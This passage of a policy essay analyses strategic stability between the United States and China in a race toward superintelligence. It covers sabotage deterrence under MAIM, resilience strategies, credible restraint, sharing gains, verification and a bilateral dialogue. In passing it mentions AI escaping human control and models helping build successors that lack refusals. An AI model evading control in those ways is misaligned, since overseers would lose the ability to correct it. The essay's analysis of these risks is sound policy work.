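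A recursion might also be too fast to stop. David Abecassis, another critic, suggests it could finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, it would take months to years. If those projections are wrong, governments would need an earlier threshold, such as a limit on the chips that one project may use, and would therefore sabotage projects that might never have become dangerous.

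Michael Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller worry most about poor intelligence. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that it might attack over a misreading, which they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that MAIM at least proposes ways to reduce it. They are right about the origin of the fear, but a formal threat of sabotage would lead armed forces to prepare for sabotage and rivals to expect it. The order in which governments adopted the parts of the proposal would also matter a great deal, because they could make the threat long before the inspections meant to stabilize it existed.

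The two sides also disagree about how much an attacker would have to destroy. Mazarr is thinking of hundreds of targets that he believes only nuclear weapons could hit, while Hendrycks and Khoja are thinking of a single project, which might depend on a few enormous sites. An attacker could perhaps interrupt that project, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner could rebuild or move the work elsewhere. The attacker would then have to continue the sabotage for as long as the owner kept trying, and each attack would risk escalation.

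#### Whether a determined rival would race anyway

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state that badly wanted superintelligence. The state would lose no more if a rival sabotaged its project than if it gave the project up, so it might as well try.

The hypothetical race over 100 units shows when they are right. Suppose a state gets 50 units if it agrees to keep level with its rival and 85 if it wins. If it races and the rival sabotages it successfully, it gets 50 minus an extra loss x, which covers wasted money, broken equipment and any further punishment. If sabotage works 60 per cent of the time, racing is worth

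0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × (50 − x) = 64 − 0.6x.

This is less than 50 only if the extra loss, x, is more than about 23 units, so sabotage that only restored equality would not deter the race. An extra loss of about 4 units would be enough if sabotage worked 90 per cent of the time, and any extra loss would be enough if it always worked. MAIM therefore requires either very reliable sabotage or a punishment well beyond the loss of the project.

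Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat would be useful even against a state that raced regardless. The state would have to divert money and effort from research to protection, and it might choose a slower method than a recursion to avoid provoking its rivals. If it refused all inspection and kept hardening its sites, other governments would learn that its intentions were hostile. This argument is plausible if rivals can find the project. A hidden project would have more time, and Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could probably prevent the attack.

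#### Whether sabotage would start a war

Wildeford and Delaney think threats of sabotage won't be believable as long as training an AI model is a normal commercial activity and bombing a data centre is not. They add that, given the nuclear threat in the 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, a Chinese government considering sabotage might decide that the risk of nuclear war was worse than the risk of American dominance.

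Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to shift as officials come to understand superintelligence. They write that few people in 1930 would have taken mutual assured destruction seriously. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence, though the prevailing reading of international law would not support this. Their own example also weakens their case. If vague American threats have kept rivals from attacking the power grid, similar threats might protect data centres, and MAIM would then deter nobody from racing.

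Stealing a rival's model weights carries less of this danger than other forms of interference, because governments already tolerate a good deal of spying. A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that such theft could count as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. But if the main worry is losing control of a dangerous model, theft would spread that model to another country.

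Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could refuse to accept MAIM by protecting and concealing its AI projects and promising massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement about what would trigger sabotage. American leaders might prefer it because slowing down under a Chinese threat would look like giving in to blackmail.

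### Protection, retaliation and reward

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three approaches to averting an attack on an AI programme. He calls the first "protect and preempt". A country can intercept attacks, hide its assets or mislead the attacker about them, strengthen its defences, and keep enough spare capacity to survive any single loss. It could also damage the rival's means of attack beforehand, but that would itself be a preventive attack and could start the war it was meant to avoid.

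Most of the losses from protection come at the beginning, whether or not anyone attacks. Extra security slows researchers down, and spare data centres earn less than busy ones. These losses would matter most to a government that valued the race highly, and private companies might refuse to accept them.

Protection may also do nothing until it is nearly complete. Suppose an attacker can choose any of ten routes into an AI company, each with a 40 per cent chance of success, and protecting a route cuts its chance to 10 per cent. If the company protects nine routes, a well-informed attacker uses the tenth and still has a 40 per cent chance. The attacker's chance falls to 10 per cent only when the company protects all ten. Backups and spare capacity, by contrast, shorten the recovery whichever route the attacker uses. They are also hard for a rival to see as a threat, since a second copy of a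 model gives its owner no new way to attack.

"Threaten and respond" relies on retaliation. It can be cheaper than protection for the United States, which already maintains large forces to deter China for other reasons. However, rivals may doubt the threat, especially if they expect to avoid blame. Mueller mentions that a government could make escalation seem more likely by placing possible targets near civilians. A supporter of MAIM would want the opposite, because sabotage is easier to survive politically when data centres are remote. Placing them in cities makes sabotage more frightening to attempt and more harmful if it happens.

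The third approach, "reassure and reward", makes restraint more attractive. Options include joint research, exchanges of technology between American and Chinese companies, openness about AI projects, and even deliberately leaving American data centres vulnerable. Mueller suggests that an international group that excluded China might still reassure Beijing somewhat if the other members could restrain the United States. He warns that reputations change slowly. A government that expects hostility will notice every action that confirms it, and a government that slowed its AI programme might get little credit for doing so.

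Deliberate vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival could do serious damage. A few nuclear warheads can destroy cities, but an attack on a few data centres might delay a rich country's AI development by only a few months. The United States would also find it hard to keep its AI industry vulnerable because many private companies own and keep expanding it.

The three approaches partly conflict. A country cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them open to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while improving its ability to attack, and the forces that make retaliation believable can look like preparations for a first strike. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one approach without harming the others, such as better attribution and more resilience. He also asks the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces.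 A government could easily follow this advice, but AI companies raise money by promising dramatic results, and foreign officials listen to them too.

### Riding out the race

Two proposals focus on resilience. The first, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however the race goes. It draws on measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A country that could "ride out" a nuclear attack would survive it and still be able to respond, so its government did not have to fire at once if it suspected an attack. Under the AI version, the United States would make its AI industry better able to withstand an attack and develop ways to counter new military capabilities that a rival gained from AI.

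The strategy could reduce the danger of an attack by either side without trying to win the race or slow it down. A Chinese attack would achieve less against a more resilient American programme, and an American government that could cope with Chinese advances would have less reason to attack China. In the earlier test for attacking, resilience lowers the share of the danger that an attack removes, and the ability to cope lowers the attacker's loss if its rival wins.

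Such a strategy would still have the drawbacks that Mueller sees in protection, above all slower work and duplicated investment. Chinese officials would probably not object to spare data centres, but a system for disabling AI-controlled drones or finding hackers' computers abroad might alarm them, since the United States could use it to support an attack. If China responded with new weapons, the United States would have to develop new countermeasures, and the expense would continue for as long as the rivalry did.

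Mazarr combines resilience with explicit restraint in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would improve its intelligence about the other and keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Both would prepare their societies for harm from AI of any origin, for example by strengthening infrastructure and practising how to run essential services during a failure.

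His case depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. He thinks software might improve quickly, while biology and strategy remain too complicated for even a very intelligent machine to master immediately, and factories would need years to turn new designs into products. On this view, there is no single moment when one country becomes able to impose its will, so the other never has to strike to prevent it. The more likely dangers are terrorists with AI-designed diseases, criminals with better hacking tools, and AI that escapes control, and sabotaging a foreign data centre would do little about any of them.

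If recursive self-improvement did produce a sudden leap in AI capability, the promises in Mazarr's strategy would be hardest to keep when they mattered most. He expects resilience to soften the shock. It would help against cyber-attacks and infrastructure failures, but a government that feared for its nuclear forces would want more protection than that. His aim of staying level in AI could also prolong the race, because neither side can be sure how close the other is and each will want a margin for error.

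### How a leader could make its restraint believable

Other states have little reason to trust the leading state's promises if it will later be strong enough to break them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might overcome this commitment problem. They ask only that it promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, even if it easily could.

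Efforts to prevent a first strike face two obstacles. A penalty that matters today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Intentions may also change, because elections bring in new leaders and current leaders may want more once they can have it. Nobody in government has ever held that much power, so a rival has no past behaviour to judge by.

Making a sacrifice does not prove that the leading state is restrained, as a simplified version of Patell and Guest's model shows. Suppose the leading state would lose 20 units in a preventive war. An aggressive government would gain 100 by exploiting its lead, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would give up as much as 20 units to prevent the war. The aggressive government would give up as much as 120, because peace would also let it gain the 100. It can therefore copy any sacrifice that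 the restrained government is willing to make. This remains true if the sacrifice is spread over many years.

A penalty that the state incurs only if it breaks its promise works better. A restrained government would never incur it, and an aggressive one would keep its promise if the penalty were more than 100 units. A penalty that large is hard to find. Breaking a public promise could damage a government's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, and a country that dominated the world would not need its reputation as much as it does now.

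#### Measures available now

Patell and Guest recommend using several weak measures together:

- Regular diplomacy would give rivals repeated evidence of American aims, and show American officials whether rivals believed them.
- AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Training does not always make models follow these documents, and somebody with the weights could undo it.
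- The president could appoint people with a record of restraint, and the Pentagon could promise closer oversight of secret weapons developed with AI.
- Congress could demand a say before any first strike.

The last measure would be of little use against cyber-attacks unless it covered covert operations. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it starts, but the law allows telling only a few leaders or delaying the notice. A bill that required consultation only for fighting by soldiers, or for operations longer than a week, might not apply to a cyber-attack.

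Any of these steps might also frighten the countries it was supposed to calm. New rules for AI-designed weapons could lead rivals to think that such weapons were nearly ready. A promise by the government might not convince a rival that the state controlled the companies, though Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers already treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power.

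#### Penalties and guarantees that technology might provide

More speculative proposals try to penalize the United States for breaking a promise not to attack, or to make breaking it impossible. One is an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it attacked. Money would be a poor choice for a country that expected explosive growth. AI chips might be better, because the United States could keep them in another country and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. An aggressive superpower might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival.

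Another idea is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Rivals would have to believe that the restriction was real, that nobody could remove it, and that the United States had no large stock of weapons without it. The weapon would also have to detect an attack correctly, even though its owner might fake an attack to unlock it or an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A simpler limit, such as a missile that shuts down inside another country's airspace, would be easier to check because it depends only on the missile's location.

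A third proposal is to automatically disable important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if there is evidence of an American first strike. This resembles the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The penalty would need to be severe to deter an attack on a rival, so it would be a disaster if someone triggered it with false evidence. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept measures like these today.

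The most complete guarantee would be AI that was unable to help one country dominate others, or that would refuse to. But developers do not know how to make models refuse reliably. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor that did not refuse. Building the same restriction into every later model might prevent this, but it would also make mistakes hard to correct and could let somebody lock in harmful goals.

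#### Why partial reassurance may be enough

Patell and Guest think restraint would be hard to prove to a rival that was certain of American dominance and hostility. A rival is more likely to be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy others. Suppose a rival gives each of these a 60 per cent chance, which makes the chance of all three 21.6 per cent. If it considers that outcome five times as bad as a preventive war, it attacks when the chance is above 20 per cent. Persuading it that the chance of the United States using the advantage to destroy others is 50 per cent, not 60, lowers the chance of all three to 18 per cent, so it waits.

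The promise also has to last only as long as the rival expects to be behind, for example three years. This makes restraint more practical in a close race than in one where a country pulls ahead permanently, which is the kind of race that causes the most fear.

### Sharing the gains

A leading state could also make losing the race less bad for its rival by giving it part of the benefit. In the winner-take-most example, the rival gets 15 units if it waits and 30 if it attacks successfully, after subtracting the 20 it loses by attacking. If the leader transferred 16 units, the rival would get 31 by waiting. The leader would keep 69, more than the 50 it would have after the attack.

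Whether the rival can rely on a transfer depends on its form. Cheap access to American AI services would help China's economy, but Washington could cut it off in a day. Mueller (in Kreps et al.) says rewards work best when they continue over time, depend on good behaviour and leave both sides with little reason to break the arrangement. Chips or model weights would be harder to take back, but they would also narrow the American lead, which would reassure Beijing but make the transfer very hard to defend in Congress. Medical or energy technology would be easier to give, but it would do little for a government that mainly feared military threats.

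Patell and Guest make a smaller claim for shared projects such as eliminating diseases. These projects could remind a rival that it too gains from American progress. A government that expected to benefit would see less to lose in coming second, even if it still distrusted the winner.

### What verification would have to show

Any agreement to limit AI would require each side to show that it was complying. According to Patell and Guest, a state would have to prove that the advanced AI systems its rival knows about lack the forbidden abilities, or would refuse to use them, and that nobody has altered them since the inspection. It would also have to prove that it has no other advanced systems. This is harder because inspectors cannot examine systems they cannot find, so they would instead have to account for most of the country's AI chips.

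Inspectors would not need to find every chip if a hidden project would take long enough. Suppose recursive self-improvement would take six months with all of a country's chips, and proportionally longer with fewer. A project using a hidden 5 per cent would then need ten years. If better methods made each chip ten times as effective, it would need only one year. An agreement that was safe when signed could therefore become unsafe without anyone cheating, and the two governments would have to keep lowering the number of chips that inspectors were allowed to miss.

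Inspections can also produce dangerous false alarms. If inspectors watch 200 data centres and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of looking suspicious for an innocent reason, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 87 per cent. If a government responded to every alarm with sabotage, it would soon carry out an unjustified attack. The two governments would need steps to take before sabotage, such as the right to ask for an explanation and to visit the site.

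Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states would permit this kind of inspection. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's armed forces, but to verify compliance for an AI model, they might have to see its algorithms and training data, which would also show a rival what to copy or attack. The same model might run businesses, plan military supply and help intelligence analysts. Vaynman and Volpe say such technology is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and are widespread.

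One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that keeps military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members could require separate hardware, isolated networks or technical markers for AI in weapons. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in underground silos and kept civilian space rockets above ground, which made similar machines easy to tell apart. Companies might cooperate to win government contracts and avoid losing access to markets.

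This could make AI-controlled weapons easier to count, but it would not reveal a recursion, the development that Hendrycks and Khoja most fear, because one could happen in a civilian company on ordinary commercial chips. To detect it, governments would still have to check how the largest groups of chips were being used. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will accept such checks only under pressure, and they see the threat of sabotage as the source of that pressure. Patell and Guest's approach would rely more on reassurance, since a government that expects an attack has good reason to conceal the sites that inspectors would want to see.

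### The American-Chinese channel

Mueller recommends that Washington and Beijing start with a dialogue about risks that worry them both. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, but the announcement is not evidence that it took place or produced anything.

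A channel for incidents addresses a narrower problem than the commitment problem. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company during a test, the two governments could use the channel to talk before either retaliated. That would work only if the developer noticed the intrusion and quickly handed over its agents' records.

Even modest reassurance could affect a decision in a crisis. In the earlier example of reciprocal fear, a government put the total chance of an attack at 19 per cent, high enough to make a very effective first strike the better choice. If talks lowered its estimate of the chance that a peaceful rival would attack out of fear from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, the total would fall to 13.6 per cent and the government would wait. Talks would not help if the rival had already decided to attack, and the rival might use them to gain time.
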